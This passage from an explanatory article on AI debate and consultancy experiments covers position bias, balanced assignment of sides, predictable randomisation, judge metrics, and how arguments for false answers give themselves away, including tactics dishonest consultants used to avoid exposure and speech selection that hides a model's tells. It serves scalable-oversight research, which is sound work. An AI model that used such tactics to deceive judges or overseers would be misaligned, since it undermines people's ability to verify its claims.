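The opposite mistake is to change only some of the labels, which damages the arguments. For example, Debater B might write, "Debater A's quotation is about a different ship." If the swap changes the names above the speeches but not inside them, this speaker becomes Debater A and seems to be criticising itself. If the swap changes only the answer list, a speaker who wrote "answer B is correct" will seem to support the opponent. The judge may then make more mistakes in the reversed version, and the swap test will count them as position bias.

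A program that swaps the debaters' names must make both replacements at once, because changing every "Debater A" to "Debater B" and then every "Debater B" to "Debater A" leaves only Debater A. It must also leave quotations from the story unchanged, or they will no longer match the text. It is simpler to have the debaters write "my opponent" and state the answers in words. Khan and colleagues also showed each debater a version of the transcript with its own speeches first, so the debater could not tell from the transcript where its speeches would appear for the judge.

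Scoring verdicts by the position of the chosen response can cause errors even when the prompts are correct. Soumik tested whether judges prefer longer responses, using 50 pairs, 34 of which had the longer response first. An earlier analysis had confused position with length. Once Soumik scored each verdict by which response was longer, three judges preferred the longer response, one was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter one.

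Order can also matter before the judge sees the debate. Khan and colleagues used a *preference model* to choose the most persuasive of the candidate speeches. They report that GPT-4-Base, one of the models they tried, had a large position bias, which may partly explain why it rated the false side's arguments lower. The bias could have this effect only if the correct and false sides tended to appear in different positions in the model's prompts. Swapping the order of the sides in the finished transcript would not change which speeches the model had selected, so experimenters should also balance the order in its prompts.

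### Debates in which the speakers take turns

In a *simultaneous* debate, both speakers write each round's speech after reading only the earlier rounds. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker also reads the first speaker's speech from the current round. Only the simultaneous format lets experimenters swap the order of a round's speeches without changing what either speaker had read.

In a three-round simultaneous debate, each speaker can answer the opponent's first two speeches but not the last. In a sequential debate, the first speaker can still answer only two, but the second can answer all three and has the last word. Reversing the finished transcript would scramble the replies and give the last word to a speaker who didn't have it when writing. Human debates like those of Michael and colleagues, where only the opening statements are simultaneous, have the same problem from the second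 speech onwards.

Rerunning the debate with the other side speaking first requires a second set of speeches and still can't isolate the judge's bias. The second speaker may win because the judge favours the last speech, or because a speaker who has read more of the debate can write a better reply.

Carro and colleagues ran simultaneous and sequential debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with four debater models and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each question had 12 debates per format, and each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. The judge decided every simultaneous debate twice, once in each order, which gave 24 verdicts per question. The sequential debates gave 12 verdicts per question, and the researchers balanced their order with a "pseudo-swap", a new debate in which the other model spoke first.

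Each of the six pairs of models had 290 sequential debates. If speaking second gave no advantage, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and about 163 wins (56%) would be enough for significance at the 5% level. The second speaker won far more often than chance in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is Carro and colleagues' evidence for a bias towards the second speaker.

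Another possible explanation is that the second speaker often received the position that the models believed and that the real judge also found more plausible. The model that opened a sequential debate had chosen its position, and its opponent had to defend the other one. The models chose after reading about an imaginary judge whose views conflicted with their own, and they often changed sides to please that judge. The real judge had no such views. If both models chose the same position, the pseudo-swap did not correct for this, because it changed which model opened but not which position came first.

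The judge's consistency makes this explanation more plausible. On average, it chose the same position in 85.9% of the sequential verdicts on a question, and Carro and colleagues suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the position such a judge favours is usually argued second, the second speaker will win many debates even if order has no effect. To separate the effect of order from the judge's preference, an experimenter would need to have each position argued first equally often within every question.

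The format made little difference to which debaters were strongest. GPT-o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats. GPT-4o was narrowly last in the sequential debates, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was last in the simultaneous ones. These rankings measure persuasiveness, so they don't measure which format makes a judge more accurate. Simultaneous speeches are still the better choice for an experiment on accuracy, because the experimenter can test and balance their order without changing the arguments.

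### Repairing a one-sided experiment

If most debates in a finished experiment had the correct side first, the best fix is to judge the saved transcripts again in the opposite order. If the judge is no longer available, the experimenter can calculate accuracy for each order and average the two figures with equal weight. This works if the order was chosen at random, even with unequal odds, but not if the correct side always came first, because there is then no accuracy figure for the other order. With 160 debates in one order and 40 in the other, the example still gives 72.5%, but the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for an even split.

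Cai and colleagues correct for order statistically in a related problem, where judges rank several chatbots and the correct ranking is unknown. Their method, DIAL, gives each chatbot a score and each judge an order effect. The log-odds that a judge prefers chatbot A to chatbot B are A's score minus B's, plus the judge's order effect if A came first, or minus it if A came second.

The order effect can be estimated even if no pair appears in both orders. If chatbot X is shown before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, adding the log-odds that the first chatbot wins each comparison cancels all three chatbots' scores and leaves three times the order effect. Debate questions don't form such loops, because each has its own two answers. To use the same approach without knowing which answers are correct, the experimenter would need at least some debates judged in both orders.

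Cai and colleagues tested DIAL in a simulation with ten items and four judges, where one order made up 75% of the comparisons. With 20,000 comparisons, the typical error in the estimated order effect was 0.039 in log-odds. Methods that ignored order had an error of 0.68, which is the size of the order effect for a judge who picks the first of two equally good responses 66% of the time. Allowing the order effect to vary strongly between pairs raised DIAL's error to 0.114.

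The method needs a lot of data. In another simulation, where the judges' verdicts also varied between pairs in ways the model did not account for, the error was 0.37 with 400 comparisons and 0.11 with 12,800. Many debate experiments have only a few hundred verdicts.

Cai and colleagues also used real verdicts from five judges that were especially sensitive to order. They kept all the verdicts from one order and only 5% of those from the reverse order. A method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human preferences on three benchmarks, while DIAL remained stable, even when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, whatever its quality. These tests measure agreement with human preferences across many comparisons, so they don't show that DIAL can recover the right verdict in a single debate, where the effect of order may differ from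 the judge's average.

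## Assigning debaters and consultants to correct and false answers

If a consultant argues for the correct answer in 80% of sessions, a judge who always agrees is right 80% of the time, even without reading the arguments. The share of sessions in which a speaker argues for the correct answer is that speaker's *base rate*, and a judge can exploit any base rate other than 50%. Debate is less vulnerable to this because every debate has one speaker on each side. But a judge can still exploit the assignment of sides if it follows a pattern, or if the judge can recognise the debater who usually argues for the correct answer.

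### Why consultants argue for the false answer half the time

Michael and colleagues set the consultant's base rate at 50% so that the judge starts at even odds between the two answers, as in debate. Suppose the consultant is correct in a share *b* of the sessions, and the judge is right with probability *s* when the consultant is correct and *r* when the consultant is wrong. The expected accuracy is

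*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *r*.

For a judge who always agrees, *s* is 1 and *r* is 0, so accuracy equals *b*. Most judges are less extreme, but any judge who leans towards the consultant scores higher when the base rate is high. If *s* is 90% and *r* is 60%, accuracy is 75% at a base rate of 50% and 84% at a base rate of 80%, even though the judge is equally good at telling true from false in both cases.

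Michael and colleagues were also concerned about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a false answer from a true one, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy is a worst-case version of this problem, because the experimenter orders the consultant to defend a false answer half the time.

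An even split makes the consultant wrong half the time. A real assistant would usually be right more often than that, and Kenton and colleagues concede that such a consultant is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat.

### Running both assignments on every question

Michael et al. chose the consultant's side at random for each session. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. ran two consultancies on every question, one for each answer.

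With 96 random assignments, the share of correct consultants will typically differ from one half by about 5 percentage points, which shifts the accuracy of the judge above by about 1.5 points. Random assignment can also give the consultant false answers on unusually easy or hard questions, which distorts any comparison between *s* and *r*. Running both assignments for each question removes both problems, because every question then has one correct consultant and one wrong one.

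The pairs also show how the judge reached its score. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| The judge's two verdicts | Questions | Score per question |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct answer both times | 45 | 1 |
| Agreed with the consultant both times | 35 | ½ |
| Disagreed with the consultant both times | 5 | ½ |
| Chose the false answer both times | 15 | 0 |

The judge was right on 80 questions when the consultant was correct and on 50 when the consultant was wrong, for an accuracy of 65%. The 30-point gap equals the difference between the 35 questions on which the judge agreed with the consultant both times and the 5 on which it disagreed both times. This gap measures how much the judge trusts the consultant, just as the signed preference measures how much it favors the first position.

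The standard error, calculated with the question as the unit, is 3.6 points here, compared with 4.8 for one randomly assigned consultancy on each of the same 100 questions. With the same effort, an experimenter who has plenty of questions could run one consultancy on each of 200 questions. That would estimate accuracy slightly better (3.4 points) but the trust gap slightly worse (6.4 points instead of 5.6). Hard questions with reliable answers are usually scarce, so pairs tend to be the better choice.

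As in a swap test, a human judge should see only one of the two versions.

### Debates between different models

When two copies of one model debate each other, the judge can't learn anything from which copy is speaking, but two different models may write in recognisably different ways. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, human debaters together quoted about 362 new characters of the story per round, while GPT-4 debaters together quoted only 127. If an experimenter set people against GPT-4 and usually gave the people the correct side, a judge could often be right by choosing whoever quoted more.

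If one model usually argues the correct side, a judge who likes that model's prose will tend to favor the correct answer, even without knowing which debater is which. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability would suggest, and they speculate that judges prefer text from their own model family. Hiding the speakers' names until each session is over, as Michael and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this kind of preference.

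Khan and colleagues dealt with the problem while measuring persuasiveness. In their notation, debater *D*₁ argues for answer *a*₁ on each of *N* questions, *D*₂ argues for *a*₂, and *J* is the judge. The win rate of *D*₁ is

ω₁(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1{*J*(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂) = *a*ᵢ₁},

where the term 1{…} counts 1 if the judge picks *a*₁ on question *i* and 0 otherwise. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so this figure depends on who got which answers. They therefore ran the debates again with the assignments flipped and averaged the two win rates of *D*₁. Written out, the average is

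ω̄₁ = ½ × [ω₁(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) + 1 − ω₁(*D*₂, *D*₁, *J*)].

The "1 −" is there because ω₁(*D*₂, *D*₁, *J*) counts the wins of *D*₂, which now holds *a*₁. If the two debaters are equally persuasive, the average is one half.

Suppose that *a*₁ is always the correct answer, and the results are as follows.

| | *D*₁ wins | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| *D*₁ has the correct answers | 85% | 85% |
| *D*₂ has the correct answers | 35% | 65% |
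| **Average** | **60%** | **75%** |

*D*₁ is the more persuasive debater by about 70 points on the Elo scale, which Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess. An experimenter who gave *D*₁ the correct side in 80% of debates would report an accuracy of 81% instead of 75%. Flipping the assignments, so that each debater argues the correct side equally often, doesn't remove the judge's preference for *D*₁ but stops it from counting as accuracy. A judge who always picked *D*₁ would then score 50%, even though *D*₁ won every debate.

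Debaters' speeches can be reused when the order of presentation changes, but flipping the assignment requires new ones, because each model has to argue for the other answer. Khan and colleagues avoided the need for new speeches in their headline accuracy figures by having each model debate a copy of itself.

### Sequences that a judge can predict

An exactly balanced schedule can help judges predict which side is correct if they learn the answers as they go. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the correct answer after every session to help them improve. Suppose an experimenter does the same and arranges consultancies in blocks of four, with two consultants in each block arguing for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, in random order. A judge who keeps count can guess which kind of consultant comes next and accept or reject the answer accordingly.

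This judge ignores every argument, guesses the kind of consultant that has appeared less often in the block, and tosses a coin when the two are level. The chance of being right in each session is:

1. One half in the first session, since nothing has happened yet.
2. Two thirds in the second, because two of the three remaining consultants are of the other kind.
3. Two thirds in the third. If the first two consultants were of different kinds (probability 2/3), the judge tosses a coin. If they were of the same kind (probability 1/3), both remaining consultants must be of the other kind and the judge is certain. This gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3.
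4. Certainty in the fourth, because only one consultant is left.

The sum is 2.83 correct answers out of 4, or 71%. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, give the same figure for the best strategy for guessing the cards in a shuffled deck with two cards of each of two kinds.

The statisticians Blackwell and Hodges studied the problem of predictable assignment in clinical trials. They considered a physician who knows which treatments earlier patients received and can guess which one comes next. The physician might turn away sicker patients when the favoured treatment seems unlikely to be next. They measured this danger by the number of correct guesses. In a block with *m* patients on each of two treatments, the best guesser gets about *m* + ½√(π*m*) − ½ right on average, so the advantage per patient shrinks as blocks get longer.

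| Block size | Accuracy of a judge who only counts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 71% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 96 | 56% |
| Independent coin flips | 50% |

Counting earlier assignments helps a judge even if they rely on the count only when the arguments are inconclusive. If the arguments are inconclusive in half of the sessions, assigning answers in blocks of four raises the judge's accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with assigning them by coin toss. The same calculation applies to a debate experiment in which each debater, or each place in the list, holds the correct answer twice in every four debates.

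Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, distinguishes *allocation concealment*, which hides upcoming assignments from the people who enrol patients, from a properly random sequence, which prevents those people from predicting assignments from past ones. A commentary, *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, objects that a predictable assignment isn't properly concealed. On either definition, hiding the schedule from a debate judge isn't enough if the judge can work it out by counting past assignments.

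A common remedy is to vary the block size and keep it secret. *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* recommends this, and *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* (2026) calls varying sizes essential wherever a trial uses blocks. Varying the size prevents a judge from being certain about the last session in a block, but it hardly reduces the number of correct guesses. The counting strategy doesn't need the block size, because both kinds of consultant have appeared equally often by the end of every block, so the judge can keep a running count over the whole experiment. If blocks of two, four and six are equally common, a judge who counts still guesses correctly 70% of the time.

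Independent coin flips solve the problem. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) lists unrestricted randomisation among the methods that eliminate the risk, whereas most changes to the blocks only reduce it. Keeping recruiters from learning the earlier assignments also eliminates the risk. In a debate experiment, that means withholding the correct answers until a judge has finished.

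An experimenter can assign consultants by coin flip and still get the exact balance of running both assignments by pairing the judges. Independent coin flips decide the first judge's assignments, and the second judge gets the same questions with every assignment reversed. Each question then has one consultant defending the correct answer and one defending a wrong answer, and neither judge can predict an assignment from past sessions, as long as the two don't discuss their sessions.

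Random assignment can also fail if the experimenter knows the schedule in advance. In the spinal injury trial, the researchers worried that hospitals would steer patients who seemed unlikely to tolerate hard exercise into the control group. Similarly, a researcher who knows that the next consultant has to lie might pick a question with an unusually plausible false answer. The spinal trial's solution also works here. Someone outside the team, or a program, holds the schedule and reveals each assignment only after the question is in the experiment.

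### When the speaker chooses the answer

Some experimenters let the speaker choose which answer to argue for, because this is closer to how people use AI systems. In *open consultancy*, which Kenton and colleagues take from Fabien Roger, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. In their own *open debate*, one debater (the protagonist) argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it. The base rate at which the consultant or protagonist argues for the correct answer is then the model's own accuracy.

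Kenton and colleagues asked the model each question directly, then selected the existing consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's reply. They chose the protagonist in existing debates the same way. The model's chosen answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always sided with the consultant or protagonist would have had the same accuracies.

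Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it had chosen the correct answer or not, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still had the higher overall accuracy on the questions with a hidden text.

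An invented example shows how this can happen at a base rate of 88%. A consultancy judge who agrees 95% of the time, whatever the consultant argues, is right on 84% of questions. A debate judge who is right 85% of the time when the protagonist is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong is right on only 81% overall. The consultancy judge has the higher accuracy even though it catches only one in twenty false answers, while the debate judge catches half.

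Errors are also rare in such a design, so the judge's performance on them is hard to measure. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task, so a speaker who is right 88% of the time would be wrong on about 15 of them. If the judge catches around half of these errors, the standard error of that share is about 13 percentage points.

Those 15 questions aren't typical either. When consultants argued for false answers, judges did worse in open consultancy than when sides were assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an assigned consultant also defends false answers on easy questions. Judges may therefore be worse at catching a model's own mistakes than their results against assigned false answers suggest.

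In a live open debate, the protagonist's role can be a clue to which side is truthful. If the protagonist always speaks first, or the prompt names it, the judge can simply pick the protagonist. The judges in Kenton and colleagues' study had no such label, because the researchers identified the protagonists after the debates ended.

### Measuring a judge when the base rate is not 50%

In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, a *proposer* writes a solution to a programming task or a logic puzzle, and a *critic* decides whether to agree with it. The two then exchange speeches, and a judge rules whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The base rate of correct solutions is the proposer's success rate, which was 60.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

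A judge that accepts every solution from this proposer would accept 608 correct solutions and 392 wrong ones out of 1,000. This judge would score very differently on each of the common measures.

- *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. It is 60.8%, the same as the base rate.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of *s* and *r*, the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. Here it is (100% + 0%) ÷ 2, or 50%.
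- *Youden's J* is *s* + *r* − 1, which is 0 for a judge who can't tell correct from wrong and 1 for a perfect judge. Here it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
- *Macro-F1* is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for the verdict "wrong". The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of times the judge gave it rightly, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times it was true. For "correct", this is 2 × 608 ÷ (1,000 + 608) = 0.756. For "wrong", it is 0, because the judge never gives that verdict. The average is 0.378.

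Youden's J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures rank judges in the same order. When the base rate is 50%, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, which is why studies with assigned sides can report accuracy alone.

The judge that always agrees is hypothetical. The Opus judge had a macro-F1 of 0.615 in consultancy, which a judge that accepts everything could not reach. When it was given only the proposer's solution, it usually erred by rejecting correct solutions.

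Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because one-sided advocacy makes judges more likely to agree, and plain accuracy can hide which kind of mistake they are making. Julian Michael, who led the experiments with human debaters, objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced verdicts. In his example, a judge who guesses at random, agreeing 90% of the time in consultancy and 50% of the time in debate, would score 0.18 in consultancy and 0.50 in debate.

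He is right about the direction, but the effect is much smaller than he suggested. For a judge who agrees at random with probability *p* when the base rate is *b*, the two F1 scores are

2*bp* ÷ (*b* + *p*) for "correct", and 2(1 − *b*)(1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *b* − *p*) for "wrong".

With *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, these are 0.64 and 0.17, which average to about 0.40. The 0.18 figure is the harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which may be its source. With an average of 0.40, random guessing would give debate an unearned lead of about 0.10 instead of 0.32.

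The researchers accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge agrees, and made the same kind of calculation for one of their own pairings. On programming tasks, the larger Qwen proposer was right 73.7% of the time. The judge agreed with it in 79.0% of debates and 86.4% of consultancies. Judges who agreed at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01, while the observed difference was 0.14.

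They also recomputed the gains from debate over consultancy using other measures and added results on mathematics problems. The table gives all gains in percentage points, with macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.7 |
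| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.0 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +3.4 |

On logic and code, macro-F1 and balanced accuracy nearly agree, so Michael's objection doesn't overturn those results. The objection matters more for mathematics with the larger Qwen models. Debate's lead there is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 6.3 in balanced accuracy, so most of the macro-F1 gain probably reflects a more even split of verdicts. The lead in balanced accuracy is still statistically significant there, and also for both pairings on logic, the larger Qwen pairing on code, and gpt-oss on mathematics.

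Balanced accuracy can also hide whether the judge's accuracy changed on correct solutions, wrong ones or both. For the larger Qwen models on code, the base rate and the gains in the table imply that debate left the judge's accuracy on correct solutions almost unchanged and raised its accuracy on wrong ones by about 28 points. When Elasky and colleagues added only the critic's opening speech to the proposer's solution, the Opus judge's acceptance rate rose by 33.3 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones. The 8.5-point rise amounts to only about four puzzles, so it may be chance. But a rise in balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee that the judge accepts fewer wrong answers, and Elasky and colleagues regard rewarding wrong answers as the most serious error in training. An experimenter with an uneven base rate should therefore report *b*, *s* and *r* separately, alongside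 any single score.

The judge's instructions matter too, because they can affect how much it trusts the speaker. The original prompt for the Qwen judge warned it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to check the solution independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and two related instructions, macro-F1 on code rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues believe the warnings had led the judge to overrule a proposer who was usually right.

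A critic that chooses its own side is also right at some base rate, and a judge can match that accuracy by copying the critic's verdict without following its reasons. In the three pairings on code and logic where debate helped, judges who saw the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts from these pairings and found that the judges had checked the solution in at least 91% of the sampled debates that ended in a right verdict. That figure excludes debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In a separate analysis, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may come from harder questions, on which critics make more mistakes, but a judge who often accepts the critic's verdict would also be expected to show such a drop.

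## How arguments for false answers give themselves away

Even if an experimenter balances the order of the answers and the assignment of sides, a debater may argue differently when its answer is false. It might give up halfway, quote passages that have little to do with its claim, or sound unconvinced. Some of these signs come from how companies train language models, and a better liar would not show them. Others come from the answer being false, and even a skilled debater can only partly hide them.

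### GPT-4 and human consultants

Michael and colleagues split their consultancies according to whether the consultant was arguing for the correct or the false answer.

| Consultant | Judge right when the consultant argued for the correct answer | Judge right when the consultant argued for the false answer | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 76 sessions | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| Human, 96 sessions | about 88% | 60% | 74% |

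The 88% follows from the other two human figures if half of the consultants argued for each answer. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges rejected GPT-4's false answers at a higher rate than they accepted its correct ones.

Michael and colleagues suggest an explanation. If the judge catches GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other answer, that is a strong sign that its assigned answer is false. An honest consultant can't give an equally strong sign that its answer is true, because a judge who finds no lie may still suspect one.

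The participants met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong in their sessions, and they developed advice for judging GPT-4. They recommended asking for a summary of the whole story, since a model defending a false answer may give away the correct one. Asking about the other answer often worked too. They also treated an argument as suspicious if it had very few quotations, or if the quotations were unrelated to the rest of the speech. The meetings also produced advice for people playing a dishonest consultant, including how to handle the question about the other answer that often exposed GPT-4. If the judge asks for evidence for that answer, the consultant can say that the story contains none, or pretend to cooperate.

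The percentages are weaker evidence of tells than they look. They are consistent with judges being right in 33 of 38 sessions when GPT-4 argued for the false answer and 28 of 38 when it argued for the correct one, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.15). When the consultant argued for the false answer, judges were right 87% of the time with GPT-4 and 60% with humans, which is much less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). But judges may also have trusted GPT-4 less in general. They sided with human consultants in about 64% of sessions and with GPT-4 in about 43%. General distrust would lead judges to reject more false answers and more correct ones, and both happened here. Accuracy was 27 points higher on GPT-4's false answers than on the human ones, and about 14 points lower on its correct answers. Overall accuracy was only 6 points higher with GPT-4, which could also be chance.

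Judges also seemed to differ in how well they could tell when GPT-4 was arguing for a false answer. In a statistical model of the results, the variation in judges' skill was 2.8 for GPT-4 consultancies, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 debates and 0.3 for human consultancies. Perhaps only some judges had learned how to expose the model, although 76 sessions are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

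Michael and colleagues attribute some mistakes to superficial behaviour and label them "overweights honest debater style". The name suggests that these judges had an idea of how an honest debater sounds and relied on it too much. The label applies to 8% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong (about two sessions) and 13% of the human debates they got wrong. The researchers classified only sessions with human speakers, so there is no count for GPT-4, whose tells were probably easier to see.

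### Models that give up on a false answer

Chat models are trained with human feedback to be helpful and honest, but debate experiments ask half of them to defend a false answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when assigned the false answer, which they call a self-defeating bias. Telling the model not to concede does not fully solve the problem. In their instructions, Michael and colleagues repeatedly told GPT-4 not to abandon its answer, but their judges could still get it to reveal the other one.

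The choice of false answer affects how often a model concedes. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, and they report that this reduced concessions because the story was then often ambiguous enough for the model to argue the wrong side. Absurd alternatives should lead to more concessions.

A short calculation shows how far concessions could have inflated an accuracy figure. Suppose the false side concedes in a share *k* of the debates and the judge is right in all of those. If overall accuracy is *A*, accuracy in the remaining debates is

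(*A* − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*).

Khan and colleagues reported that model judges were 76% accurate in debate. If 10% of the debates had ended in a concession, accuracy in the rest would have been 73%, and if 20% had, it would have been 70%. More than half of the debates would have needed a concession to bring the rest down to the naive judge's 48%. Concessions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit of debate, but they could still account for a difference of a few points between two models or two prompts. The calculation also leaves out half-hearted speeches, in which the model keeps its answer but admits that most of the evidence is against it.

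Selecting the most persuasive speeches can hide the weakness of arguments for false answers. When Khan and colleagues chose each speech from more candidates, consultants with false answers gained more than consultants with correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. They attribute this to models trained on human feedback already arguing well for the truth and badly for falsehoods, which gives selection more room to improve false arguments. The ratings of the 16 candidate speeches in debates support this explanation. They varied more for the false side than for the correct side, so the model could produce a persuasive false argument but often didn't.

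Selection works better when more of the candidate speeches are free of tells. If each candidate for the false side has a 10% chance of containing no tell, at least one of 16 will be free of tells 81% of the time, and a three-round debate could be free of them throughout 54% of the time. With a 1% chance, these figures drop to 15% and 0.3%. Selection can therefore remove an occasional slip but can't do much about a habit that appears in nearly every speech.

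With GPT-4-Turbo consultants selected in this way, human judges did worse when the consultant defended a false answer than when it defended the correct one, the reverse of the pattern with GPT-4. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the false answer and the judge failed to get key evidence out of it. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that didn't, much as the skilled human consultants had done. The GPT-4 sessions took place in the summer of 2023, and the GPT-4-Turbo test began that December. The judges, models and procedures all differed between the two studies, so the reversal may have several causes. The cues that give away one model's false arguments are a poor guide to another model's, or even to the same model's when an experimenter selects its speeches.

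### A shortage of quotations

A debater who defends a false answer has to find support in the story for something the story doesn't say. Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying what the speakers could write. Judges were much more accurate when speakers could use only quotations than when they could also use their own words. Accuracy was lower when speakers had no quotations at all. These results suggest that the false side relied on its own prose to fill the gaps its quotations left.

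A debater who repeats quotations, invents them or quotes something irrelevant may have run out of good ones, but may also just be weak, whichever side it is on. Michael and colleagues told GPT-4 not to reuse quotations, yet 26% of the material it quoted in consultancies and 35% in debates had appeared before, compared with 2% and 3% for people. Those percentages combine correct and false sides, so they don't show that repetition marks a false answer. Khan and colleagues found more invented and duplicated quotations among their weaker debaters, counting a quotation as invented if it was longer than seven words and had no overlap with the story's text. In the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the debater with the *correct* answer had often repeated its quotations.

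Thirteen of the 16 annotators who answered a questionnaire for Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. Experimenters would want this if the annotators weighed what the quotations said. But if they merely preferred the speaker who quoted more, the amount quoted would be a cue, which any speaker could fake by adding passages that prove little. Human consultants quoted about 402 new characters of the story per round, out of a limit of 500, while GPT-4 quoted 169.

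False answers also tend to have some real support, because experimenters choose plausible ones. One debate published by Michael and colleagues is about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The false side could quote Pashkov himself: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

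After the first speeches, the judge gave the false answer a probability of 70%, partly because the correct side's quotations seemed not to mention arms, which the judge found "a little sketchy". The correct side pointed out that they did mention arms, then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to frame them. The judge ended up 99% confident in the correct answer, reasoning that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not disputed any of it. The cue behind the first impression was misleading, and the judge reached the final verdict from the content of the quotations. In a consultancy on the same question, where a human consultant defended the false answer and nobody quoted the later passage, the judge got it wrong.

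### Arguing against one's own belief

A speaker may also argue less persuasively because it doesn't believe its assigned answer. To test this, Carro and colleagues first asked each model about 300 subjective scenarios, five times each, and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the scenarios and discarded any where a model's answer changed, which left the 145 questions used in the debates.

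All four models had an advantage when they defended their own beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. But their arguments seemed better when they argued against those beliefs. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position the model believed and one against it, without knowing which was which. It more often chose the argument against the model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). Those arguments were also slightly more aggressive. GPT-5-chat chose them as the *less* attacking of the pair 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027).

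Carro and colleagues call this a paradox. They cite research finding that lying takes people more mental effort and often leads to longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt whether this applies to language models, which work very differently.

The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation, as they may be for the apparent advantage of speaking second. In the simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same position. If the debater believed the judge's favourite position on 80% of the questions, it would win about 71% of the time when defending its belief (0.8 × 84.5% + 0.2 × 15.5%), even if it argued equally well for both positions. This would also explain why the better-rated arguments lost. GPT-5-chat rated the quality of the arguments, but the debate judge decided which position was right and may have kept to its own view against a better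 argument. An experimenter could check by asking the judge for its opinion before it reads any arguments. If debaters still did better when defending their beliefs on questions where the judge was initially undecided, those beliefs would be a more convincing explanation.

The study therefore doesn't establish that models sound unconvinced when they argue against their beliefs. The quality ratings suggest they may even sound more convinced, because a judge who takes clarity and plentiful examples as signs of sincerity would tend to pick the position the model doesn't believe.

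Signs that a speaker disbelieves its own argument can reveal only what the speaker believes, which is not always the truth. A judge who could read a model's beliefs perfectly and relied only on them would be wrong on exactly the questions the model gets wrong. This may partly explain why the judges in Kenton and colleagues' open consultancies trusted right and wrong choices about equally, since a speaker who is sincerely mistaken has no lie to reveal. When debaters have read a hidden story and the judge hasn't, the debaters' beliefs are nearly always true, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the judge has detected belief or truth.

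### Cues that point the wrong way

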